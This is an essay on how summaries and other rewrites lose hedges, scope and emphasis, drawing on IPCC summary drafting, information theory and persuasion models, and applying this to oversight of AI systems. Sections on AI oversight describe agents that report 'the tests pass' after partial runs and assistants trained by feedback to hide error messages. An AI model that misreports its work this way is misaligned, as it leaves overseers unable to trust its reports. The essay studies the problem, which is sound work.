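# Loss of meaning when expert findings are rewritten for less expert reviewers, and what it implies for AI oversight

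## Expert findings, their rewrites and the reviewers who depend on them

Experts mostly write for other experts, while many of the people who must act on their findings cannot follow the originals. Someone therefore rewrites the findings. Governments read a short summary of a climate assessment, patients read a plain-language account of a drug trial, and the user of an AI system reads a brief message about hours of automated work. Such a rewrite can lose part of the meaning without containing a single false statement. Here is an invented sentence by a corrosion engineer:

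> Below 40 °C, the new coating may slow corrosion in steel water pipes for up to five years, although one of the three test sites showed no benefit.

Three colleagues each rewrite it for the manager of a city waterworks, who has to decide whether to buy the coating.

- Faithful: "In steel water pipes that stay below 40 °C, the coating might slow corrosion for as long as five years. One of three test sites saw no benefit."
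- Without the hedge: "In steel water pipes that stay below 40 °C, the coating slows corrosion for as long as five years. One of three test sites saw no benefit."
- With a wider scope: "The coating might slow corrosion in water pipes for as long as five years. One of three test sites saw no benefit."

The engineer's sentence is the source text, meaning an expert's or AI model's account before any rewriting. A rewrite is any version of it made for another reader, such as a summary, a simplification, a paraphrase or a rearranged proof. The manager is a weaker reviewer, meaning a person or model that must judge a piece of work but could not have produced it or fully assessed the source text. "Weaker" refers only to the task at hand, and the manager may know far more than the engineer about budgets. Fidelity is how far a rewrite supports the same conclusions as its source text, with the same scope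 and certainty. A manager who reads the faithful version might pay for a trial on a few cold pipes. The version without the hedge makes a bulk order look safe, and the version with the wider scope could lead the manager to put the coating on hot-water mains, where nobody has tested it.

### Five kinds of change

Omission means leaving out content that would change a reviewer's judgement, such as the failed test site but not the brand of the sensors. Every summary is shorter than its source, so length alone isn't evidence of omission. *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026), a study of language models retelling real events, counts selective omission only when a retelling leaves out content "beyond what its length requires". *InfoLossQA* (2024), which used the model GPT-4 to simplify abstracts of clinical trials, includes a small example. One simplification dropped the words "acute/chronic",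 so it no longer told readers that the trial had looked at both short-term and long-term effects.

Altered certainty is a change in how sure the text sounds. Removing a hedge, such as "may" or "suggests", makes a claim sound more certain even if every other word stays. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from radiology. A radiologist's report said that extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone was possibly due to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, among other diagnoses. A language model asked to paraphrase the report attributed the space to the disease outright, which could lead a doctor to treat the disease too early. Removing "police said" has a similar effect, because it presents one party's claim as fact.

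Rewriting can also make findings sound less certain. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) compared 1.1 million pairs of findings and found that journalists tend to tone down findings from a paper's abstract and overstate those from its limitations section. Scientists may write differently in the two sections, so the pattern does not show that journalists treat limitations carelessly.

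The scope of a finding is the population, conditions and time to which it applies. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) illustrates widened scope with a result about type 2 diabetes in older people that becomes one about everyone with diabetes. A rewrite can also broaden the outcome measured, as when "reduced risk of stroke and diabetes" becomes "has health benefits".

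A rewrite can keep the content but shift the emphasis by changing its order or prominence. The pipe sentence would discourage a buyer if it opened with the failed site. A post on the computer scientist Henry Yuen's website, *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes a mathematical write-up by an OpenAI model with this fault. The write-up covered routine setup at length and then introduced the decisive step deep inside the paper, "without any fuss or fanfare". An expert could still find that step, but a weaker reviewer would have had little reason to look there.

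Added content is anything in the rewrite that the source text lacks, such as a new fact, a value judgement or a cause. If an engineer reports only that coated pipes corroded less, a colleague who writes that the coating protected them has added a cause.

The five kinds overlap. Deleting "below 40 °C", for example, both omits a phrase and widens a claim. They can also cover ordinary mistakes. *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* has a category for retellings that swap perpetrator and victim, which amounts to removing one claim and adding another.

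### True sentences and misread ones

Suppose later tests show that the coating works in every pipe at every temperature. Both of the unfaithful rewrites then turn out to be true. They were still poor guides on the day the manager had to decide, because they promised more than the engineer's evidence could support. Belem and colleagues accordingly treat expressed certainty as separate from factuality, which is whether a claim is true, and from calibration, which is whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Omission can do the same damage, since every sentence left standing may be correct. Checking a rewrite against the world, one sentence at a time, therefore does not measure its fidelity. Somebody has to compare it with the source text, and the weaker reviewer is badly placed to do that. (The reverse also holds. A perfectly faithful rewrite of a mistaken finding is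 false.)

Readers can misunderstand even a faithful rewrite. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) point out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* that people view a 10% chance of dying more negatively than a 90% chance of surviving, though the two are equivalent. They also cite evidence that readers interpret words like "unlikely" differently depending on how bad the outcome would be. So even if a rewriter copies the expert's word exactly, the reader may infer a different probability from the one the expert meant.

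### How the IPCC gets from chapters to a summary

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, condenses its findings for governments and afterwards publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. McSweeney (2021) reports in *IPCC*, a comparison for the news site Carbon Brief, that more than 200 authors spent three years on the physical-science volume of the Sixth Assessment Report (AR6), which is over 3,000 pages long. Its Summary for Policymakers (SPM) is about 40 pages.

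An IPCC fact sheet (2024) describes how the panel's reports and their Summaries for Policymakers (SPMs) are written and reviewed. Authors draft the chapters, and experts comment on them. The authors then write a second draft of the chapters and a first draft of the SPM, and experts and governments review both at once. After the authors prepare final versions, governments send written comments on the SPM, and their delegates approve it line by line in a plenary session. Reviewers made 206,478 comments on the Sixth Assessment Report (AR6). About 61,500 were on first drafts of the chapters, before any SPM existed, and about 13,900 came in the final government round.

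Delegates negotiate the wording of the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers (SPM), with authors present to keep each change consistent with the chapters. Governments then endorse the chapters without discussing each line, which the IPCC calls "acceptance". After that, authors may change the chapters only to make minor edits or where consistency with the SPM requires it, so the rewrite can, within limits, change the source text.

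Length also limits what the SPM can include. Piers Forster, one of its drafting authors, told McSweeney that the team had to merge findings because including many numbers would have made the AR6 summary too long.

To carry certainty through all this, the IPCC uses calibrated language, a fixed vocabulary with two main scales. The confidence scale runs through very low, low, medium, high and very high. Authors choose a level by weighing the evidence (its type, amount, quality and consistency) against the degree of agreement. The likelihood scale attaches words to probabilities:

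| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | at least 99% |
| Very likely | at least 90% |
| Likely | at least 66% |
| About as likely as not | between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | at most 33% |
| Very unlikely | at most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | at most 1% |

A newcomer would not guess exactly what these terms mean. "Likely" covers everything from 66% up to certainty. "About as likely as not" is an actual estimate of probability, and Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use it to express ignorance. Confidence describes the evidence rather than a probability. When Allan, Arias and colleagues, in *Summary for Policymakers* (2021), report low confidence in long-term trends in the frequency of all tropical cyclones, they mean that the evidence does not settle the matter, not that a trend is improbable.

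Readers can just as easily misread a change of scale between reports. The Fifth Assessment Report's Summary for Policymakers rated a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation this century "very unlikely", or 0 to 10%. The Sixth Assessment Report instead gave medium confidence that no abrupt collapse will happen before 2100, and "medium confidence" does not correspond to a percentage.

Some of a finding's meaning is given outside the sentence that states it. Allan and colleagues write that human influence is "very likely the main driver" of the worldwide retreat of glaciers since the 1990s. One footnote in the SPM gives the range for "very likely", and another defines "main driver" as responsible for more than half of the change. Under the guidance, a likelihood term also normally implies high or very high confidence, which authors then need not state. Anyone who copies only the glacier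 sentence into a briefing omits both definitions and the convention about confidence.

The absence of a hedge also carries information. Authors may state a finding as plain fact where the evidence is overwhelming, as they did for human influence on the warming of the atmosphere, ocean and land. A journalist who drops "likely" from another finding implies that the evidence for it is overwhelming too.

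The SPM does list the chapter sections on which each finding rests, so readers can go back to them. It is less certain that authors apply the vocabulary consistently. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, noted that the framework had not changed since 2010, despite criticism that authors had used it unevenly in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the lines between its scales were unclear. (Janzwood counts three scales, because authors can also report evidence and agreement directly, as in "limited evidence, medium agreement".) AR6 will remain the latest full assessment for some time, since countries had still not settled when the next set of reports will appear, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (4 December 2026).

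### AI oversight

AI oversight means checking what an AI system has done or produced and deciding whether to rely on it. Reviewers may lack the time or skill to do this. AI agents are models that carry out many-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), supervising them is hard to scale because they may act faster than a person can review and may work outside the reviewer's expertise. Even experts can lack the necessary skill. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with work that no single specialist could verify from end to end.

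Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites Bowman and colleagues' 2022 definition of it as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows the supervisor to be any evaluator, human or not, that is weaker than the system under review. Developers use models to check other models because there is too much output for people to read, and developers may have better grounds to trust a less capable model than the one it is checking.

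Much of this research concerns elaborate protocols, such as debates in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. In everyday use, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it, one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. That person often relies on an account written by the same model. IPCC authors also summarise their own chapters, but hundreds of outside reviewers can check the summary against the chapters, while the user of an AI system often has nobody to do that.

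Less expert reviewers get three kinds of rewrite. A restructured solution is a proof, program or calculation reorganized so that a less able reader can follow it. In a work report, an agent tells its user what it did and what resulted, while the full detail stays in the action log, the automatic record of the agent's commands and edits. A reasoning summary is a shorter account of a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The reader sees the summary instead of the trace.

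The five kinds of change apply to all of these. An agent that runs three of twelve tests, sees them pass and reports "the tests pass" has widened the scope of a true finding. A reasoning summary that presents a guess as a deduction makes the guess seem more certain than it was.

### Why reviewers cannot simply read the original

Reviewers would often be no better off with the source text than with a rewrite. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was made with the company's model Claude and consisted of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code and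 several independent checking programs had confirmed it. The proof is correct, but almost nobody can read it, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge published no accompanying paper in ordinary language.

A proof checker verifies the steps of a proof so that people don't have to, but someone must still confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the ordinary one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, shows how easily the two can differ in meaning. Two short lines of code appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, but the statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and zeros satisfy the equation.

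The same post covers 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who learns only that the paper "comes with Lean code" may assume that Lean has verified the whole paper.

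When a finding has no formal version, experts have to check it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* acknowledges that correctness in specialised fields is hard to establish without expert review. After one of the company's models disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, outside mathematicians checked the argument and then, OpenAI reports, wrote a companion paper to explain it. They understood the original argument before they rewrote it. Few work reports or reasoning summaries are written by someone with that understanding, and no proof checker can certify a climate assessment or an agent's account of what it did.

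## What theory says a weaker reviewer can learn from a rewrite

Information theory sets a limit on what a rewrite can achieve. Suppose a rewriter works only from the source text and has no other evidence about the question. Call the truth T, the source text S and the rewrite R. Mutual information, written I(T; S), is the average number of bits by which reading S reduces uncertainty about T. The data-processing inequality is then:

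> I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

This inequality means that a rewrite made only from the source text cannot carry more information about the truth, T, than the source does. The two sides are equal when the rewrite keeps everything that bears on T, so cutting a sensor's brand may lose no relevant information. The inequality also applies to each further rewrite, so a summary of a summary can at best keep what the first summary kept. It does not apply when the rewriter also consults the raw data or a second study, which is how a knowledgeable editor can correct an expert's mistake.

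### What a confidence mark is worth

In an invented example, an expert reports 100 findings. The expert marks 80 of them "high confidence", and these are right 95% of the time. The expert marks the other 20 "low confidence", and these are right 55% of the time. A reviewer who knows these rates accepts any finding that is at least 80% likely to be right. If a rewrite leaves out the marks, the reviewer can't tell the two groups apart. Since 87% of all the findings are right, the reviewer accepts all 100.

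| | Findings accepted | Wrong findings accepted | Right findings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the marks | 80 | 4 | 11 |
| Without the marks | 100 | 13 | 0 |

Without the marks, the reviewer accepts 11 more right findings but also nine more wrong ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on the stakes. The 80% threshold suits someone for whom one wrong acceptance cancels out four right ones. On that scale, the reviewer scores 76 − (4 × 4) = 60 points with the marks and 87 − (4 × 13) = 35 without them.

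The confidence marks reduce the uncertainty about whether a finding is right from 0.56 to 0.43 bits, so they carry about 0.13 bits per finding. That figure does not measure how much harm deleting them does. A reviewer with a 50% threshold loses nothing, because they accept all 100 findings with or without the marks. A reviewer with a 90% threshold would accept the 80 high-confidence findings if they were marked, but rejects the whole report without the marks. Depending on the reviewer's threshold, deleting the marks can lead to too much trust or too much caution.

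Real readers, including readers of IPCC reports, seldom know the rates behind such marks.

### Why rewriting can still help

A rewrite can help a reader even if it adds no information, because mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could learn. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but anyone else learns almost nothing until somebody supplies the plain text.

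Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a particular reader. Let V be the set of prediction methods available to that reader. Hᵥ(T) is the reader's average error in predicting T without the text, using the best method in V and measuring error in bits. Hᵥ(T | S) is the same quantity when the reader has the text. The usable information is the difference:

> Iᵥ(S → T) = Hᵥ(T) − Hᵥ(T | S)

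If V contains every possible method, this quantity equals ordinary mutual information. For a more limited reader, processing the text can increase it, as decrypting a message does.

The gap between the two measures can be almost total. *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) compares a random string of n bits with a scrambled copy, made with a function that is easy to compute but assumed to be infeasible to reverse. Each version determines the other, so both contain the same n bits of information. A reader with the plain string can check whether a random selection of its bits includes an odd number of ones by counting them. With only the scrambled copy, no reader with realistic computing power can answer noticeably better than a coin toss. Human readers are in a similar position with the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although it was not deliberately scrambled.

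The two measures also fit together. For a reader who already knows how often findings are right overall, the following holds when T is simply whether a finding is right:

> Iᵥ(R → T) ≤ I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

The source text limits what a reviewer can learn from a rewrite. A good rewrite brings a weaker reviewer closer to that limit but never raises it. Prover-verifier games, which train a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check, are one attempt to get closer. How much usable information a text contains also depends on the question. From a plain-language summary, a patient may learn much more about what a drug does than from the original, but less about how sure the researchers are.

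Order can matter to a limited reader too. In the classical theory, the order of two passages doesn't change the total information they carry. But *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models learn better from English text in its normal order than from reversed text. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) applies the same idea to checking AI-made discoveries in physics. The idea gives some theoretical support to the worry about write-ups that bury the decisive step, though the evidence comes from training models, not from observing reviewers.

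A text can also become more useful to one kind of reader but not to another. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) used more than six million Etsy listings to measure how much a language model could learn from a listing about whether an AI agent would select the product. That amount rose by 0.143 bits after the release of ChatGPT, over 40% of the largest possible increase, while a study with human readers found little or no change. So a rewrite that helps a weaker model check some work may not help the person relying on that model.

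The definition of usable information also assumes that readers make the best use of their abilities. Under that assumption, usable information cannot be negative on average. Frey and Ethayarajh note that it can be negative for a single text, meaning that the reader would have predicted better by ignoring that text. A reviewer who mistakes fluent prose for competence may regularly do worse than if they had ignored the text.

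### When the rewriter gains from acceptance

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses a sender who, unlike the rewriters discussed so far, has a stake in the decision. In its main example, 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions and chooses how to investigate, but must report the result honestly. A perfect investigation would produce 30 convictions. The prosecutor does better with one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those incriminated are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, despite knowing exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

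The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100. The judge would have been right just as often by acquitting everyone without an investigation, so only the prosecutor benefits from the information.

The reviewer of the 100 findings faces a similar problem if the rewriter gains from every acceptance. With an 80% threshold, the reviewer accepts all the findings if they are unmarked, so the rewriter does best by deleting the marks. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that a sender gains nothing from disclosure if the receiver would take the sender's preferred action without it.

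A stricter reviewer, with a 90% threshold, would reject an unmarked report, so the rewriter has to disclose something. The rewriter's best policy is to recommend the 80 high-confidence findings mixed with 11 of the others, chosen at random. About 82 of the 91 recommended findings are right, which is just over 90%, so the reviewer accepts them all. Because one error cancels out nine right acceptances for this reviewer, the padded list is worth less than two points, compared with 40 for honest marks.

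*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) extends this to an AI system that knows the answers to many yes-or-no questions. A person tries to guess as many answers correctly as possible, while the AI system tries to get the person to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the answers are statistically independent, the AI system's best strategy leaves the person with no more correct guesses than they would have made alone. If the answers are related, a hint about one can reveal something about another, and the person may benefit. But the benefit is at most half the distance between the person's unaided score and a perfect one, so the score can rise by at most 50%. In the most favourable case that Yachbes and Tardos construct, which has six questions, it rises by about 26%.

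All of these results assume that the sender commits to a rule for disclosure and that the receiver knows the rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption for cases such as drug trials, where researchers must register the design before they collect data. They also prove that the sender gains at least as much with commitment as in models where the sender can make any claim without penalty, or must tell the truth but can leave things out. This limits what a sender could gain without commitment, but only if the receiver reasons perfectly about the sender's motives. A reviewer who mistakes the padded list for the expert's own high-confidence findings would expect 95% of it to be right.

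*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a central bank whose report follows an official rule with some probability and otherwise contains whatever a political leader wants. The firm reading the report cannot tell which. Users of AI agents are often in the same position, since they don't know what determined the wording of an agent's work report.

### When the reviewer sees only part of what happened

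Rewriting can make acceptance more likely even when nobody intends it to. Many developers train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of a model's behaviour and training favours the kind they prefer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, ask what happens if those people see only part of the behaviour. In their example, an assistant tries to install software by typing commands. The installation fails, and one version of the assistant discards the error messages. An evaluator who sees no errors may assume the installation succeeded and prefer that version, in which case training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

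The general argument is short. For any behaviour,

> apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Training on the evaluator's preferences selects the behaviour with the highest apparent value. If this behaviour is truly worse than the best one available but appears at least as good, the evaluator must overestimate it more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call an increase in overestimation "deceptive inflation". They use "overjustification" for reducing underestimation in a way that lowers true value, as when an assistant clutters its output with needlessly detailed logs. They prove that at least one of the two must occur in this case if feedback is unlimited and the evaluator always sees the same thing when the same events happen.

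In their proof, Lang and colleagues assume that what evaluators see depends on the state of the environment. They set aside the case that matters most for work reports, in which an AI system tells people the outcomes of its own actions. An agent that writes its own report has more ways to mislead than the assistant in their model, so there is little reason to expect the problem to be milder.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) distinguishes missing evidence from evidence that a reviewer cannot judge. In its example of the second problem, a person may see every line of an attempted proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. Supplying the full action log solves only the problem of missing evidence. A rewrite can make hard material easier to judge, but usually by showing less of it.

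As a remedy, Lang and Forré propose modeling what evaluators believe they saw. In an earlier experiment, people watching a video thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers know that evaluators believed this, they can interpret the evaluators' praise as praise for grasping. But developers would need a good account of the evaluators' beliefs, and Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can specify these exactly.

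### Choosing between experts

A reviewer who cannot judge a finding might still be able to judge the experts who produced it. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, when the novice has no opinions in the field worth relying on. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and appraisals, interests and biases, and track records. He observes that novices may see only "very truncated versions" of an expert's case, but he does not ask how rewriting affects the five kinds of evidence.

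Rewriting damages the experts' arguments most. Much of an expert's case consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which a novice can't check. He thinks novices can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. A summary that gives each side one paragraph removes this evidence. It also replaces the experts' manner with the rewriter's. Goldman already distrusted quick, smooth answers because a well-coached witness can give them, and a language model can make any argument read smoothly.

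A reviewer who reads several matching summaries of one report may mistakenly count each as separate evidence for its claims. Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if that person would be just as likely to follow the first whether the claim was true or false. He calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector, and someone who summarises a report without checking it fits the description. By the data-processing inequality, ten such summaries together carry no more information about the truth than the report itself, though their agreement can reassure a reader about what the report contains. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption.

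A reviewer can still check the experts' credentials and interests if the rewrite names the experts and their funders. The funders can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a comparison by Friedberg and colleagues in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. But the rewrite may still omit the rewriter's own interests, and an expert's doctorate is no evidence that someone else summarised the work well.

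Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because claims that only experts can assess today may be easy to check later. Few people can calculate whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens. A rewrite preserves this evidence only if it keeps the prediction precise. "New Mexico may see an eclipse next century" is almost impossible to score. A reviewer who keeps score learns how reliable the expert and the rewriter are together, which is useful if the same pair will produce the next report. But a track record takes time to build, and jurors and many users of AI systems have to decide before one exists.

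Some philosophers doubt that novices can use such evidence well, even when they hear from the experts directly. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that this evidence will not reliably lead novices to better-justified judgements. Goldman reached a mixed conclusion and left open what kinds of intermediary might help.

### The size of the losses

None of this theory predicts how much a typical rewrite loses. The data-processing inequality allows a rewrite to lose nothing or everything, and the result about partial sight guarantees a failure without giving its size. In the 100-findings example, the damage depends on numbers that somebody would have to measure. When the marks are deleted, the reviewer with the 80% threshold loses 25 points because the low-confidence findings are right only 55% of the time. If they were right 75% of the time, the reviewer would lose five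 points, and at 85% the reviewer would lose none, having accepted those findings anyway. It would also take observation and experiment to find out how often rewriters drop such marks, what readers then do, and how quickly information disappears over repeated rewrites.

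## IPCC chapters, drafts and approved summaries compared

The IPCC publishes its drafts and the comments on them, so researchers can measure how expert findings change from the chapters to a draft Summary for Policymakers (SPM), and from that draft to the approved text.

In both rewrites the SPM must stay consistent with its chapters, and governments must agree that it is before approving it (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016, *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*). The SPM's authors judge whether each change meets this rule, but Hughes found in *The Politics of Approval* (2024) that sentences can still become vaguer or disappear. The rule protects readers better against added claims than against omission, because a vague sentence seldom contradicts the chapters and a deleted one cannot.

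### Which findings reach the summary

Janzwood counted calibrated terms, such as "high confidence" and "very likely", in the three IPCC special reports from 2018 and 2019 on 1.5 °C of warming, on land, and on the oceans and frozen regions. The count extended a 2017 study by Mach and colleagues that compared SPMs with chapter executive summaries. Janzwood also included the main text of the chapters, which far fewer people read.

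Terms expressing low certainty were fairly common in that main text but nearly absent from the executive summaries and SPMs. The 2017 study had found that low-certainty statements became rarer in SPMs between the Fourth Assessment Report (AR4) and the Fifth (AR5).

Ratings of evidence and agreement, such as "limited evidence, high agreement", also became less common. The SPM on 1.5 °C contains none, and they make up only 1.5% of the calibrated terms in the land SPM and 0.5% in the ocean SPM. Authors mostly convert them into confidence ratings. Under the IPCC's conversion grid, "medium evidence, medium agreement" becomes "medium confidence", and "limited evidence, high agreement" can too. A minister who reads "medium confidence" therefore can't tell whether a few studies agree closely or a larger number agree only partly.

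Janzwood also interviewed 14 people who were either lead authors on the land and ocean reports or members of the IPCC Bureau, which trains and supports authors. All thought that SPMs should mainly present the most robust knowledge. One author said that space was limited. Another imagined governments objecting to low-confidence findings: "Tell us the things you know, not the things you don't know." Such findings can still reach the SPM if policymakers care about the subject and an author defends them vigorously. Under IPCC guidance, authors should reserve "low confidence" for areas of major concern.

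Leaving out uncertain findings is different from making them sound surer. The invented expert had 80 high-confidence findings and 20 low-confidence ones. If a summary contains only the 80, correctly marked, readers can rely on each statement, but they don't learn about the other 20 and may think the field has fewer open questions than it does. If the summary instead marked one of the 20 as "high confidence", readers would trust a finding with only a 55% chance of being right. Either change raises the share of high-certainty terms, so counting terms can't show which one occurred. The interviews suggest that uncertain findings were left out. To detect whether any were made to sound surer, somebody would have to follow individual findings from the chapters into the SPM.

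Merged findings would be a good place to look for lost meaning. Janzwood found many cases where authors had combined two findings, each with its own rating, into a broader one with a single rating. Interviewees said this was common practice, and one said the team had taken care to keep a clear "line of sight" to the evidence. The single rating can still mislead readers. For example, a chapter might give high confidence to the finding that heat reduces wheat yields and low confidence to the finding that it makes wheat less nutritious. If the summary gives high confidence to the finding that heat harms wheat, a reader may apply that rating to both effects.

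Approval sessions may not catch such a mistake, since interviewees said that delegates rarely focus on particular uncertainty terms. Authors don't always pay them much attention either. Some left the ratings until the end, and several blamed inconsistent use on lack of time. One team lowered its rating for glacier projections to "medium confidence" because the models were simple, but an author said the team had not done this consistently. Only two of the 14 interviewees had worked on an IPCC physical-science volume, where likelihood terms are most common, so practice there may differ.

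### What changes between draft and approval

Mach and colleagues compared eight approved SPMs, four from AR4 and four from AR5, with the drafts that governments had received for review. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. The average AR5 summary grew from 8,309 words to 10,518, excluding figures and tables. Governments evidently do not use approval mainly to shorten the text, but a longer summary can still omit an important sentence from the draft.

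Mach and colleagues then examined all 886 revisions to one summary, the AR5 SPM on the impacts of climate change, and assigned each revision up to two purposes. The SPM's authors made 598 of the revisions before the plenary session, while responding to governments' written comments, and the other 288 came during the session. The table gives the main purposes as shares of all those assigned at each stage.

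| Purpose of the revision | Before the plenary | In the plenary |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigor | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| Emphasis | 9% | 12% |
| Comprehensiveness | 8% | 15% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |
| Degree of qualification | 5% | 6% |
| Balance | 3% | 5% |

The plenary made about a third of the revisions but added 46% of the extra length, partly because delegates wanted more examples relevant to their own decisions. "Degree of qualification", the category closest to expressed certainty, accounts for only 89 of the 1,772 purposes, but changing one hedge can matter more to a reader than many clarifications. The category also does not separate stronger claims from weaker ones.

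The people who classified these revisions had helped to produce the summary. According to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, Christopher Field, one of the four researchers, had co-chaired the working group behind it. Mach and Michael Mastrandrea had also been among the report's editors. Mach did the coding, and Patrick Freeman, the only one of the four who was not an editor of the report, checked it. The team considered its familiarity with the text an advantage, and insiders do know reasons for changes that nobody else can reconstruct. But unlike the word counts, the classifications depend on judgement, and the team was judging its own work. An editor may remember a change as a clarification when an outsider would call it a concession.

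By the same counts, the section on international cooperation in the AR5 summary on mitigation (ways to limit climate change) shrank from 677 words to 233. The summary also lost three figures and ten figure panels that showed greenhouse gas emissions by region or by countries' income group. Bayer and Crippa (2025), in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, think governments very likely feared that such groupings would set a precedent for who must cut emissions or pay.

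The SPM of AR5's synthesis report lost a 156-word box on Article 2 of the United Nations climate convention, which sets the goal of preventing dangerous interference with the climate. Agreement on the topic was possible, because a box about the same article survived in the impacts SPM and grew from 445 words to 593. Mach and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how the chairs ran the sessions.

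Sensitive passages more often grew. Findings on global economic impacts went from 113 words to 259, and those on the so-called hiatus in warming from 54 to 128. The extra words might explain a finding or obscure it, and a word count can't show which. Mach and colleagues, who had run the process, generally see expansion as helpful, but they accept that extensive cuts may distort an SPM by narrowing its scope and balance.

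### Whose comments authors accept

Most of the 886 revisions came before the plenary, so governments' written comments deserve as much attention as the plenary debate. Bayer and Crippa studied the comments on the mitigation SPM of the Sixth Assessment Report (AR6). The 43-page draft received 4,954 comments, or about 115 per page, and the text grew from 17,359 words to 22,212 after the review.

Governments concentrated on passages that touched their national interests. Countries with more oil wealth per person commented more overall. The researchers' model predicts that Spain, which has almost no oil, would make about three comments on an average passage, and Saudi Arabia about 13. Countries with large industrial sectors were especially likely to comment on carbon capture and storage (CCS), which traps carbon dioxide and stores it underground. Those with large farming sectors were especially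 likely to comment on land use. These are correlations, and they describe what governments tried to change rather than what they achieved.

The draft said that bringing industry's emissions towards net zero would require several new processes, as well as CCS "for remaining CO2". Norway asked to delete those last three words. Without them, the sentence would no longer have limited CCS to the emissions left over after other measures. Saint Lucia, by contrast, wanted to add at least a footnote about the drawbacks of CCS.

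Norway's request failed, according to a sample of comments in Crippa and Bayer's *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (2026), a later study of which comments succeeded. Crippa and Bayer excluded comments that were purely editorial, came from the European Union or covered several points or passages, which left about 3,600. Authors acted on 31% of these, and 8% led to a deletion. Any change that addressed a comment counted as acting on it, however small, so these figures are weak evidence of how much the meaning changed.

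Authors were more receptive to the governments of the countries where they worked. The model predicts that authors would act on 43% of a country's comments if no academic on the team responsible for the passage worked there, and on 63% if about a third of the team were academics working there. The predicted share of comments leading to deletions also rises, from 4% to 8%, although the statistical evidence for that is weaker.

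Crippa and Bayer doubt that governments directly pressure authors, because they found no clear effect for authors outside universities and research institutes, a group that includes ministry staff. They suggest instead that academics have career reasons to please their governments, which make appointments and fund research. In their survey of 225 IPCC authors, two thirds agreed that the reports affect national research strategies and funding priorities. About half had felt, or heard colleagues describe, a conflict between protecting the report's scientific integrity and promoting their own research.

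A more innocent explanation is that countries with strong researchers in a field may send better comments about it, which authors should accept. Crippa and Bayer adjust for general differences between countries and between passages, and they check that the length, readability and technicality of comments do not explain the result. But they have no measure of whether a comment was correct.

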